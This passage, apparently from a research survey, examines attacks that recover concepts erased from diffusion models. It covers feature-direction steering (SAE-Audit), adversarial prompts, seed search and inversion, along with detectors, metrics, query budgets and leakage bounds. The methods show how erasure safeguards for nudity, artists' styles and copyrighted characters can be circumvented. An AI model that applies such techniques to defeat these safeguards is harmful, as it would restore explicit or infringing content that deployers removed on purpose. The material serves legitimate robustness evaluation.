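At each chosen block they trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations only, and then used it to encode both models. The two models thus share one list of features, which makes it possible to compare a feature's response before and after erasure. Let $d_i$ be the activation of feature $i$ for a cat prompt minus its activation for the matching dog prompt, with mean $\mu_{N,i}$ in the original model and $\mu_{E,i}$ in the erased one. Leaving out tiny constants that prevent division by zero, the scores are

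$$A_i=\frac{|\mu_{N,i}|}{\mathrm{Std}(d_{N,i})},\qquad R_i=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mu_{E,i}}{\mu_{N,i}},0,1\Big),\qquad V_i=A_i(1-R_i).$$

$A_i$ measures how reliably the feature distinguishes cats from dogs in the original model, and $R_i$ is the share of that difference that survives erasure. With invented numbers for three features:

| Feature | Mean difference, original | Standard deviation | Mean difference, erased | $A$ | $R$ | $V$ |
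|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Pointed ears | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Fur | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Whiskers scores highest because it is specific to cats and erasure removed nearly all of the difference between cats and dogs on this feature. Pointed ears is also specific to cats, but most of its difference survived. Erasure removed the whole difference for fur, but fur barely distinguished cats from dogs before erasure.

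A feature can have a low $R$ even if erasure didn't damage it, because each model follows its own trajectory. A feature that responds to visible whiskers, for example, will stay near zero if the erased model is generating an empty street. The team therefore repeated the comparison for cats erased with UCE, giving both models the same latents. The selected features were still much weaker in the erased model, with a median $R$ between 0.03 and 0.13. But the rankings changed a good deal, and the top-ten lists from the two comparisons shared only two, two and four features at the three blocks.

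SAE-Audit keeps the ten highest-scoring features at each block. It gives each one its original-model difference $\mu_{N,i}$ and sets all other features to zero. The decoder turns this list, $\pi$, into a direction, which the audit adds to the erased model's activation $h$:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\pi).$$

The strength is $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ converts the direction back to the scale of the block's activations. In the two-entry example, with only whiskers selected and $\sigma=1$, the direction is $2\times(0.8,0.6)=(1.6,1.2)$, so a strength of 0.5 adds $(0.8,0.6)$. The audit adds the same vector at every position and in all 50 steps, but only when the network runs with the prompt rather than the null text. The direction is the same for every test prompt and seed.

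The team tried strengths from 0.5 to 32, and every recovery needed at least 8. This may be partly because the averages cover positions all over the image, which dilutes local features. If a cat fills an eighth of the image, the average for a feature active only on the cat is an eighth of its value on the cat. A strength of 8 would restore that value, but across the whole image.

### Which concepts came back

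Shi and colleagues tested ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen concepts: four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters and logos, and nudity. Of the 78 pairs of concept and method, 67 had enough usable cases. Most of the others lacked enough because the erased model still generated the concept, which happened with seven of SPEED's thirteen concepts.

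As a control, the team assigned the same feature values to randomly chosen features. They counted a pair as recovered if, compared with the control, the detector's scores were significantly higher and the success rate was at least 20 percentage points higher.

| Kind of concept | Contrast rule | Rel rule | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 15 of 23 | 20 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| Nudity | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
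| Styles | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Characters and logos | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

With the better rule for each pair, SAE-Audit recovered 26 of 28 object and nudity pairs but 14 of 39 style and copyright pairs. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because choosing the rule after seeing the test results favours the method, and because earlier test results had influenced some design choices. The gap between the two groups also appears with either rule alone. SAE-Audit recovered 19 of 28 object and nudity pairs and 3 of 39 style and copyright pairs with the contrast rule, and 25 of 28 and 12 of 39 with the rel rule.

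The next table gives success rates for the objects and styles, again with the better rule. Random features reached at most 8% in any of these tests.

| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | 100% | 96% | 79% | 62% | 34% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 18% | 92% | 56% |
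| Van Gogh | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% | not tested |
| Monet | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| Kirchner | 89% | 5% | 0% | 6% | 6% |

Each figure is based on only 16 to 40 images. The result for cats under UCE was also much worse in a later test on new scenes, where 7 of 48 images passed.

ESD-u was the hardest method to reverse, with 5 of 13 pairs recovered, compared with 35 of 54 for the other five methods. Unlike ESD-u, the versions of those five tested here changed only cross-attention, so they left the layers that turn an added direction into a picture largely intact. The results of the completion experiment by Lu and colleagues were consistent with this.

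Images that pass the detector aren't always good pictures. The bicycle direction under the rel rule filled images with repeated frames and crowded out the person named in the prompt. In some failed attempts, cat fur covered the image without forming a cat. Both results are unsurprising when the same vector is applied at every position, because it can add fur but can't specify where the head belongs. By a CLIP-based measure, 31 of the 40 recovered pairs kept their scene.

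### Comparison with other directions

Almost any large disturbance might disrupt an erased model's usual behaviour, so Shi and colleagues compared SAE-Audit with other directions. One alternative used features chosen by SAeUron's rule, with the original model's values left unscaled. They scaled every other alternative to the length of SAE-Audit's direction before setting the strength. Every method used the frozen erased model, with no picture of the concept and one generation per test case. These are average success rates over the 67 pairs under the rel rule.

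| Direction added | All pairs | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit | 40% | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| Adapted SAeUron features | 35% | 62% | 22% | 20% | 21% |
| Features with the largest difference | 22% | 57% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| Dense mean difference | 20% | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
| Another concept's direction | 4% | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Random features | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

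Random features and another concept's direction had low success rates, which shows that the direction's content matters, not just its size. The noise probe by Lu and colleagues also succeeded only 4% of the time when limited to a single image.

SAE-Audit's advantage over the adapted SAeUron features is much less certain. SAeUron scores a feature by its share of all feature activity when the concept is present, minus its share when the concept is absent, without using the erased model. Under the contrast rule, SAE-Audit averaged 21% and SAeUron 19%. Under the rel rule, SAeUron had the higher success rate on 23 pairs, while SAE-Audit was significantly better on 18. In a test on cats under UCE that used the same blocks, dictionaries and strength for several selection methods, SAeUron's features succeeded in 21 of 48 images and SAE-Audit's in 8.

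Still, choosing suppressed features works better than ignoring suppression. In that same comparison, ranking by specificity alone ($A$) gave one success, and ranking by specificity and survival ($AR$) gave none. Across all 67 pairs under the contrast rule, suppressed features succeeded 22% of the time and surviving ones 4%. This would happen if erasure had removed a signal that later layers still need, but also if "suppressed" mainly picks out features that accompany a visible cat, since the erased model isn't drawing one.

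### Why a dense direction does better on styles

The plain average difference, a dense direction, did better than SAE-Audit on styles, 37% to 24%. All of SAE-Audit's style successes came from Seurat, whose paintings consist of small dots. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, the dense direction met the 20-point margin on 9 of 14 pairs, while SAE-Audit recovered none. Against ESD-u, the dense direction brought back Monet's style in 88% of images.

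The likely reason is that a style slightly changes many things, such as the colours, the edges and the texture of every surface, and ten features per block may leave out most of these changes. *SAEmnesia* (2025) notes that autoencoders trained without labels can spread one concept over several features. The dense average keeps all the small contributions, and averaging over positions doesn't dilute a style much because it covers the whole image. For a cat, the same average includes a lot that has little to do with cats, so at a fixed length, less of the vector represents the cat.

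This explanation is plausible but untested. Cywiński and Deja removed styles by blocking only the highest-scoring features, which suggests that a few features can matter a lot. But removing a style is easier than restoring it, because restoration requires every necessary part, and disabling just one may be enough to spoil the style. Their dictionary had also learned from 81,600 prompts covering 50 styles, far more variety than SAE-Audit's dictionaries had.

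Where the addition is made also matters. Every style audit under the contrast rule used a block at the very start of the network, where the dense direction averaged only 2%. All those under the rel rule used a late block that Cywiński and Deja had independently found best for styles.

The dense direction mostly restores brushwork, often without the composition that the prompt asked for. The recovery of Seurat's style is similarly shallow. Adding "a pointillist painting" to the detector's options as an alternative to "Seurat" lowered the success rate against ESD-x from 94% to 19%, while the rate for the original model's own images fell only from 88% to 75%.

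A style may still be recoverable even when an audit fails to recover it. SAE-Audit recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD-x in at most 12% of images, but Concept Inversion, using 25 reference pictures, recovered it in every image. Even copying the original model's activations into the three blocks chosen by the contrast rule did not recover the style, so SAE-Audit failed here because of the choice of blocks, not features.

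### What the added direction brings with it

Shi and colleagues caution that their audit measures how the erased model responds to a direction it is given, not how much knowledge it has kept, because both the dictionary and the feature values come from the original model. When the concept returns, the erased model might have kept the ability to draw cats and lacked only the internal signal to do so. The addition might also have bypassed the edited layers, or the network might have assembled something catlike from the information supplied.

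The direction certainly carries some of the concept. The team added an early version of the cat direction to a model from which ESD-x had erased cats. When they prompted the model for dogs, the detector found a cat in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 without the direction and 3 with random features. On truck prompts, it found cats in 5 of 40. Adding the direction therefore works rather like adding the word "cat" to the prompt.

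Passing activations through the autoencoder can restore an erased concept by itself. When an earlier version of the method did this to a UCE model without adding anything, cats returned in 16% to 34% of images, depending on the dictionary. A dictionary trained only on the original model can presumably pull activations back towards what that model would have produced. The final method avoids this by adding back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

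On the other hand, the direction is too small to contain a picture. It has at most 3,840 numbers (three blocks of up to 1,280 each), far fewer than an inverted seed, and they stay the same for every prompt and seed. So when SAE-Audit produces a recognisable cat in a new scene, most of the image must come from the erased model.

Activations supplied from an original model can make an image classifier recognise a class that was left out of its training. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, took classifiers that had unlearned a class and shifted selected features towards the original model's values for the same image, by ten times the difference between the two. Under this test, most of the twelve unlearning methods seemed to have kept the class. However, a classifier retrained without any birds also seemed to have kept them, as its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to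 99.6%.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, since the retrained classifier started from a network already trained on a large general collection of images. Pretraining can explain why the classifier still had features for wings and beaks. It explains less well why the classifier chose the label "bird", which none of its retraining examples had. The original model's values, amplified ten times, may have contributed to that choice.

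## What do success rates and similarity scores measure?

Under the rel rule, SAE-Audit restored bicycles in every test image, but the bicycle frames crowded out the person the prompts also asked for. A person detector found someone in at least 99% of the images from the original and erased models, but in only 1% of those in which Shi and colleagues had restored the bicycle. The success rate is accurate, but the images didn't show everything the prompts described.

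Success rates and similarity scores answer different questions, and an attack can do well on one and badly on another.

| Question | Usual measures | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept present? | Attack success rate, concept reproduction rate, CLIP similarity to the concept's name | Whether the object is whole and the rest of the picture is right |
| Does the image match a target picture? | PSNR, LPIPS, DINO, DreamSim | Good new pictures of the same concept |
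| Is it a good image that fits the prompt? | FID, scene scores, human ratings | For FID, whether the concept appears at all |
| Does the attack work reliably? | Success on new prompts and seeds, with one attempt each | Rare failures or successes, if the test is small |

### Detectors and cutoffs

To calculate an attack success rate, researchers run a detector $F_c$ on the images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from $n$ attempts and count the scores that reach a cutoff $\tau$:

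$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[F_c(x_i)\ge\tau\big].$$

Weng and colleagues calculate their concept reproduction rate the same way, but with GroundingDINO, which detects objects specified in text. Both rates depend on the detector and the cutoff. Shi and colleagues chose some of their cutoffs by testing look-alikes. A motorcycle could score up to 0.41 as a bicycle and a car up to 0.52 as a truck, so they required 0.6 for bicycles and 0.7 for trucks.

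A strict cutoff helps because detectors give nonzero scores to fragments of an object. When SAE-Audit restored only a cat's fur, or one eye and a nose at the edge of the frame, the cat score rose from 0 to between 0.1 and 0.2, below the cutoff of 0.25. These images don't count as successes, but they would raise an average detector score. In one test on trucks erased with ESD-u, the average score reached 0.59, although only 3 of 24 images passed. Images that didn't pass in the truck tests included box-shaped buildings and piles of pipes and wheels.

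Detectors that must choose from a short list of labels have another weakness. CLIP-based classifiers usually multiply each label's similarity $s_j$ by about 100 and convert the results to probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{100s_i}}{\sum_j e^{100s_j}} .$$

If an image has a similarity of 0.22 to "Van Gogh" and 0.19 to each of four other labels, Van Gogh gets a probability of 83%, even though the image matches none of the labels well. Adding the label "an orange surface", with a similarity of 0.25, would lower Van Gogh's probability to 5%. Something similar happened in one SAE-Audit test against ESD-u, where the images were nearly uniform orange fields but had an average Van Gogh score of 0.72, compared with 0.92 for the original model's paintings. None passed Shi and colleagues' cutoff of 0.951.

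Success rates also rise when an attack counts as successful if the erased style is among the classifier's top few guesses. RevAm uses the same classifiers for reward and evaluation, which could also inflate its success rates.

If a detector's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Let $s$ be the share of real churches that it recognises and $f$ the share of other images that it mistakes for churches. The true rate is then

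$$p=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s=0.90$ and $f=0.05$, a reported success rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of 29%, but a reported rate of 8% corresponds to only 3.5%. False positives therefore matter most when an attack rarely works. The correction assumes that the error rates hold for attacked images, which may contain odd textures and fragments not found in ordinary test photographs.

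CLIP similarity to the concept's name doesn't force a choice between labels, but it is hard to interpret on its own. In the shuffled-church check by Rusanovsky and colleagues, similarity to "church" barely fell, while a classifier's confidence dropped almost to zero.

### Matching a target picture

Inversion attacks try to reproduce a particular picture, so researchers can compare the result with the target. PSNR does this pixel by pixel. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

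$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared error. This can reward the wrong image. Take a target with black and white stripes one pixel wide. A copy shifted sideways by one pixel is wrong everywhere and scores 0 dB, while a plain grey rectangle scores 6 dB. PSNR also punishes blur only mildly, so a reconstruction of a Van Gogh painting can score fairly well with the right colours and layout but little of his brushwork.

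LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a pretrained network and compares their activations at several layers. A lower value means a closer match. LPIPS is less sensitive than PSNR to small shifts and more sensitive to lost texture, but it still compares corresponding regions, so an image of the same church from another angle would score badly.

DINO is an image encoder trained without captions or labels. The cosine similarity between two images' DINO features can distinguish objects that share a name, such as two different churches. CLIP was trained with captions and may produce nearly the same features for both churches. DreamSim combines features from several such encoders and adjusts them to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

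These measures suit TINA+, which should return the target picture, better than RevAm, which should produce new pictures of the concept. For RECALL, which starts from a reference picture, a very close match could even be a sign of copying. An accurate reconstruction also doesn't prove that the model retains the concept, since Xiang and colleagues found that unconstrained inversion can make even a randomly initialised network reproduce a target.

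### Image quality and the rest of the scene

FID compares two sets of images. It uses a pretrained network to convert each image to a vector and then compares the sets' means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and covariances, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big).$$

FID compares only the means and covariances of image features, so quite different sets can score as identical. Suppose there is only one feature, and its values for the real images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that produces only the values −1 and +1, equally often, has the same mean and standard deviation, so its FID is 0. FID can't be used to judge a single image, and it tends to be too high for small samples. It also depends on the reference set, so excellent pictures of castles could have a low FID against everyday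 photographs even if the user asked for churches.

*RUB* (Xuan and Li, 2025), a benchmark for robust unlearning, uses FID and the Inception Score when models fill in missing parts of forgotten pictures. The Inception Score rewards images that a classifier labels confidently, as long as the labels vary across the set. It doesn't compare the images with real ones. Xuan and Li conclude that no metric suits every unlearning task.

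To check whether the rest of the scene survives, Shi and colleagues compare three images made from the same prompt and seed: one from the original model, one from the erased model, and one from the erased model under attack. With $e(x)$ for an image's CLIP vector, their score is

$$\rho=\frac{\cos\big(e(x_{\mathrm{attacked}}),e(x_{\mathrm{erased}})\big)}{\cos\big(e(x_{\mathrm{original}}),e(x_{\mathrm{erased}})\big)} .$$

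An attacked image must score at least 0.9. The median similarity between the original and erased images was 0.69, so an attacked image typically needs a similarity of about 0.62 to the erased image. An attack that changed nothing would score $1/0.69\approx1.45$, so the image must also pass the concept detector.

Of 1,076 images that passed the detector across both versions of the audit, 687 (64%) also met the scene requirement. The share is 84% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 51% with 0.95. The team chose the 0.9 cutoff after looking at 11 of the 134 audits, so the exact percentage deserves less weight than the general finding that many successful images lost much of their scene. The median score for successful images was 0.82 for bicycles, 1.02 for cats and 1.12 for Seurat, but a high score can't show that a dotted picture is in Seurat's style.

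Human raters can judge the object and its surroundings together. Three people rated 80 images from tests in which UCE had been used to erase the concept of cats from the model. The table shows how many images out of 20 met each criterion.

| Images | Recognisable cat | Other objects and setting | Relations between them | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| Erased model | 1 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
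| Random features added | 2 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| SAE-Audit | 12 | 17 | 16 | 10 |

A case counts as a success in the last column only if at least two raters approved the same image on every criterion. SAE-Audit succeeded in 10 of 20 cases and the random control in 1 of 20. Both got the rest of the scene right equally often. This is better evidence of useful recovery than a detector score, but it covers only one concept and one erasure method, and the bicycles would probably have done worse.

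### How search effort changes the result

A success rate describes an erased model under a particular attack. In M-ErasureBench, for example, adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't query the erased model, recovered the concept from Receler in 14.8% of images. Words learned on the original model recovered it in 12.4%. Words and seeds found on Receler itself worked far more often.

The success rate also depends on how many queries the attacker makes. In September 2026, Mansi and colleagues tested this on SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few sampling steps. They erased sexual content with three methods and ran text-based attacks with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the average success rate rose from 0% to 65% for UCE, from 0% to 60% for TraSCE, which steers sampling without retraining, and from 0% to 8%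 for ESD.

A test that stopped at 100 queries would have made all three methods look perfectly robust. The success rates were still rising at 10,000 queries, so they may not have reached their maximum. Results also varied more between runs as the query budget grew, and UCE's highest run reached 80%.

Xuan and Li report the number of steps an attack needs alongside its success rate. They found that success also depends on the attack budget in image classifiers, where the budget is how much an attacker may change each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, increasing that limit from 8 to 16 brightness levels out of 255 raised accuracy on a class forgotten with SalUn from 7% to 27%.

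Shi and colleagues compared several attacks on the same 67 pairs of concept and erasure method. The SAE-Audit figure comes from the contrast rule.

| Attack | Concept information supplied | Work | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise probe, one image | None beyond the prompt | 1 image | 4% |
| SAE-Audit | Activations from the original model | 1 image, after building the direction | 21% |
| Noise probe, best of 24 | None beyond the prompt and the choice of best image | 24 images | 39% |
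| UnlearnDiffAtk | A target picture from the original model | About 400 optimisation steps per test case | 42% |
| Concept Inversion | 25 pictures | 5,000 training steps per pair, then 1 image | 66% |

The noise probe would look almost twice as effective as SAE-Audit if the best of its 24 images were compared with SAE-Audit's single image. When each method generates one image, SAE-Audit succeeds about five times as often. The best-of-24 comparison is useful for assessing an attacker who needs only one picture and can discard 23 failures, while the single-image rate matters to a user who needs a dependable tool.

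If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k .$$

With $p=0.04$ and $k=24$, this gives 62%, well above the observed 39%. One reason is that the chance of success varies widely between cases. For cats, the best of 24 images passed in every case against ESD-x but in only 8% of cases against UCE, so extra attempts often went to cases that were already easy or nearly hopeless. The 24 attempts also used different noise settings, so they weren't exact repeats.

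More attempts also give the detector more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed images, it will accept at least one of 24 failures about 21% of the time. Shi and colleagues, for example, had to add a filter for blank images after a CLIP-based detector accepted completely black images from the noise probe.

### A bound on average leakage

Because a failed search doesn't prove that no successful prompt exists, Mansi and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit on how often the concept appears. They start with the embedding $x_c$ of a prompt for the concept and consider a neighbourhood around it,

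$$\mathcal S_r(c)=\{x_c+U_c\alpha:\|\alpha\|_2\le r\},$$

where the columns of $U_c$ are directions related to the concept and $r$ limits the distance. In the experiments, $U_c$ is a single direction found by a simple classifier. The quantity to bound is

$$p^*=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D_c,\ \xi}\big(O_c(g_{\theta}(x,\xi))=1\big).$$

The embedding $x$ comes from a chosen distribution $\mathcal D_c$ over the neighbourhood, and $\xi$ is the sampler's random noise. The erased model $g_\theta$ maps $x$ and $\xi$ to an image, and $O_c$ is an ideal test of whether the concept appears in that image.

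Two imperfect classifiers replace the ideal judge. One checks whether an altered embedding still represents the concept, and $\hat p_1$ is the share of embeddings that fail this check. The other examines images generated from embeddings that passed, and $\hat p_2$ is the share in which it finds the concept. With $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ for the classifiers' measured error rates and $m$ for the total sampling margin, the theorem states that

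$$p^*\le\hat p_1+\hat p_2+\hat e_1+\hat e_2+m$$

with a chosen level of confidence. It treats every failed embedding as a possible leak, which makes the bound higher but keeps it safe.

The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent yes-or-no trials, the probability that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

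$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For example, a margin of 1.5 percentage points with $\delta=0.004$ needs about 12,270 images. The text checks use a margin of 0.5 percentage points with $\delta=0.001$, which needs about 138,156 embeddings. Mansi and colleagues obtain these embeddings from 600 prompts per concept by making many small changes to each, so the guarantee covers prompts close to those 600, not every way of asking for the concept.

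Their worked example is violent content in SDXL-Turbo before any erasure. The terms are 26.8%, 15.8%, 13.4%, 13.7% and a total margin of 4%, so the true rate is at most their sum, 73.7%, with 99% confidence. But the image classifier found the concept in only 15.8% of images. The other 57.9 points allow for failed embeddings, classifier errors and sampling. A high bound can therefore come from poor classifiers as well as from a model that often generates the concept.

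The listed bound exceeded the success rate of every text attack tested in 32 of 36 combinations of model, erasure method and type of concept. Some of the bounds look too low, though. UCE's bound for artistic styles on SD-Turbo is 5.1%, but the theorem adds the error rates of the two classifiers, reported as about 6% and 7% on that model, as well as the sampling margins. The listed values probably leave out some of these terms, in which case they aren't the upper limits that the theorem guarantees.

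The four cases in which an attack exceeded the bound wouldn't contradict the theorem in any event, because the theorem bounds an average over $\mathcal D_c$, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. An embedding that always restores the concept adds almost nothing to the average if $\mathcal D_c$ rarely produces that embedding. Mansi and colleagues note that the prompts in these cases were mostly meaningless strings, which their search direction may have missed.

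Chosen latents escape the bound for the same reason, because $\xi$ is random. Suppose that one seed in a million produces a church. This adds 0.0001 percentage points to the average, but an attacker who finds such a seed and controls the sampler can use it every time. Inversion attacks also often use null text, which needn't lie near any prompt for the concept. A guarantee against chosen seeds would have to limit the worst result over a stated set of latents $\mathcal Z$,

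$$\max_{z_T\in\mathcal Z}\ \Pr(\text{concept appears}\mid z_T),$$

and averaging over random noise can't provide that.

### How much a small test can show

Many of the tests described so far used about 50 images per concept. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates for a result $\hat p$ from $n$ independent images. For 95% confidence, with $u=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{u^2}{2n}\pm u\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{u^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{u^2}{n}} .$$

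An attack that succeeds in 23 of 50 attempts has an observed success rate of 46%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 60%. Another attack with 27 successes would score 54%, but 50 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish the two. Even 0 successes in 48 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

SAE-Audit's main results include a 76% success rate (29 of 38 images) for cats erased with UCE. In a new test, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the audit from public weights, fixed every setting in advance and generated 48 images in six new kinds of scene. Seven images (15%) passed with SAE-Audit and none with random features. The 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 87% for the original result and 7% to 27% for the new one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

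The rate was lower in the fresh test partly because, unlike the main test, it kept cases in which the original model drew no detectable cat. That model drew one in only 21 of 48 cases. But even if all seven successes were among those 21, SAE-Audit's rate would be 33%, still far below 76%. The new scenes, the rebuilt model and the influence of earlier test results on the method's design may explain some of the remaining gap.

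The fresh test still provides evidence of an effect. SAE-Audit and the random control used the same prompts and seeds, and SAE-Audit succeeded in all seven cases where their results differed. If neither were better, the chance of seven independent differences all favouring the same method would be 1 in 64. The gain was 14.6 percentage points, less than the 20 the team had required in the main tests.

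These calculations assume independent images, but images of the same scene often succeed or fail together. With $m$ images per scene and a correlation of $r$ between their outcomes, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

If the 48 images consist of eight from each kind of scene and the correlation is 0.2, they carry about as much information as 20 independent images, and the interval for the fresh test widens to about 5% to 36%. M-ErasureBench's 150 images per category are similarly limited. They come from five short prompts with 30 seeds each, so they test reliability across seeds much better than across prompts.

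Success rates also need a baseline. In a small trial on Flux.1-schnell, a faster version of Flux, SAE-Audit's method produced a detectable English springer in 11 of 48 images (23%). Random features produced a springer in 8 images, and the erased model did so in 6 without any intervention, so the chosen direction can account for only a small part of the 23%.

### What a report of an attack must state

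For an attack that recovers churches, a comparable report would first identify the exact erased model and state whether the attacker had the weights, the original model, pictures of churches, or control of the starting noise. It would list the prompts and seeds and explain any exclusions, including cases where the original model failed to draw a church or the erased model still drew one. It would also name the detector, its possible labels and the cutoff, and state whether the attack used the detector's scores during its search.

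Researchers should report the success rate for a single image and for the best of $k$, and say who or what picked the best. They should also plot success against queries, optimisation steps or computing time, so that readers can compare attacks at equal effort. Finally, they should give results on the same prompts and seeds for the original model, the erased model without an attack, and a random change of the same size.

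Papers should report results as counts, with an uncertainty interval calculated with images from the same prompt or scene treated as related. If a paper claims that an attack produces usable pictures, people should check a random sample that includes failures. Attacks that reproduce a target also need a similarity score, and attacks that create new images need a check for copying.

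## How can one tell whether a recovered concept came from the model?

Even a carefully measured success rate measures only how often an attack produces the erased concept, such as a church, and not whether the concept came from the model. The attack may have supplied it, because a target photograph, a set of example pictures and the original model's half-finished latent all contain information about what churches look like. A network that never learned to draw churches might still turn that information back into a picture. To check this, one can estimate how much information the attack supplied and run the same attack on a model that never learned the concept.

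### What each attack supplies

The table shows what several attacks add to the concept's name. Where the attacker picks from a fixed list, the table gives the added information in bits; $b$ bits are enough to pick one of $2^b$ options. UnlearnDiffAtk picks tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, so each token adds at most 15.6 bits.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Most it can carry | New for each image? |
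|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, random seed | Nothing | 0 | No |
| Noise probe | The choice of the best of 24 images | 4.6 bits | Yes |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Three or five tokens, found using a target picture | 47 or 78 bits | Yes |
| RevAm | Corrections learned from a scorer's ratings | 56 numbers | Yes |
| Concept Inversion | An embedding fitted to example pictures | 768 numbers | No |
| SAE-Audit | Directions from the original model's activations | 3,840 numbers | No |
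| Partial completion | The original model's half-finished latent | 16,384 noisy numbers | Yes |
| TINA+ | A seed computed from the target picture | 16,384 numbers | Yes |
| LURE | Weights retrained on three pictures per concept | The whole denoising network | No |

An attack that reuses the same information for many images, as Concept Inversion does, leaves more for the model to contribute.

For the smallest amounts, simple arithmetic limits what the attacker's choice can explain. Suppose an attacker picks the best of $N$ images, and image $i$ shows the concept with probability $p_i$. Then

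$$\Pr(\text{at least one success})\le\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i=N\bar p .$$

The noise probe by Lu and colleagues recovered objects from ESD-u in 27.7% of cases by keeping the best of 24 images. The average success rate per image must therefore have been at least $27.7/24\approx1.2\%$. Unless the classifier was wrong that often, the erased model was producing some of these objects without help. The same bound is useless for UnlearnDiffAtk, because three tokens allow about $10^{14}$ combinations, and even a tiny average chance of success would be enough for the attack to find one that works.

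Two kinds of recovery use no picture of the concept. In the first, the concept returns under ordinary random seeds. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* describes the original model as having distinct peaks in the space of starting noise where the concept is strongly active. Standard erasure lowers the highest peak but leaves other active regions, which random sampling sometimes hits. In the second, the concept returns after unrelated fine-tuning. In examples from *Unstable Unlearning*, several erasure methods stopped Stable Diffusion from drawing Iron Man, but further training on unrelated images brought the character back.

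### A random network that "recovers" Van Gogh

Xiang and colleagues ran a negative control for inversion, which supplies the most information per picture. They replaced Stable Diffusion's denoising network with a randomly initialised one and tried to reconstruct 50 targets in Van Gogh's style and 50 of a celebrity. The random network had learned nothing about any picture, so every success in this test is a false positive. The table also gives the DINO similarity between result and target, where a higher value means a closer match.

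| Inversion method | Van Gogh: success / similarity | Celebrity: success / similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM | 48% / 0.73 | 86% / 0.70 |
| TINA | 60% / 0.77 | 88% / 0.73 |
| TINA, starting from a noised picture | 28% / 0.63 | 60% / 0.59 |
| TINA+ | 0% / 0.43 | 0% / 0.40 |

TINA, the team's earlier attack, appeared to recover Van Gogh from an untrained network as often as TINA+ did from an ESD model. Making the inversion more accurate also made the false positives slightly more common.

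A network that always predicts zero noise shows how this can happen. With $\epsilon_\theta=0$, each inversion step only multiplies the latent by $C_1$, and the whole run gives

$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\;z_0 .$$

In Stable Diffusion, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ is about 0.07, so the "seed" is the picture at 7% of its strength. Sampling then divides by the same factor and returns the picture exactly. The network contributes nothing, so this would work equally well for a church, a face or a page of text.

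A random network's predictions aren't exactly zero, so it reconstructs less accurately. But Xiang and colleagues found the same symptom in the random network. The latent's overall size shrank during inversion, when it should have grown towards that of pure noise.

### How the energy constraint works

TINA+ looks for this shrinkage. It measures the size of a latent by its *energy*, the sum of its squared entries, $S_t=\|z_t\|^2$. If $z_t$ really were the clean latent $z_0$ with the usual amount of noise added, its energy would be

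$$S_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|\epsilon\|^2+2\,(z_0^{\top}\epsilon)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)} .$$

The last term averages zero, because the noise is as likely to oppose the picture as to agree with it. The energy of the noise, $\|\epsilon\|^2$, averages $D$, the number of entries. The expected energy is therefore

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D .$$

For the spread, $z_0^{\top}\epsilon$ has variance $\|z_0\|^2$ and $\|\epsilon\|^2$ has variance $2D$. The two are uncorrelated, so their contributions add:

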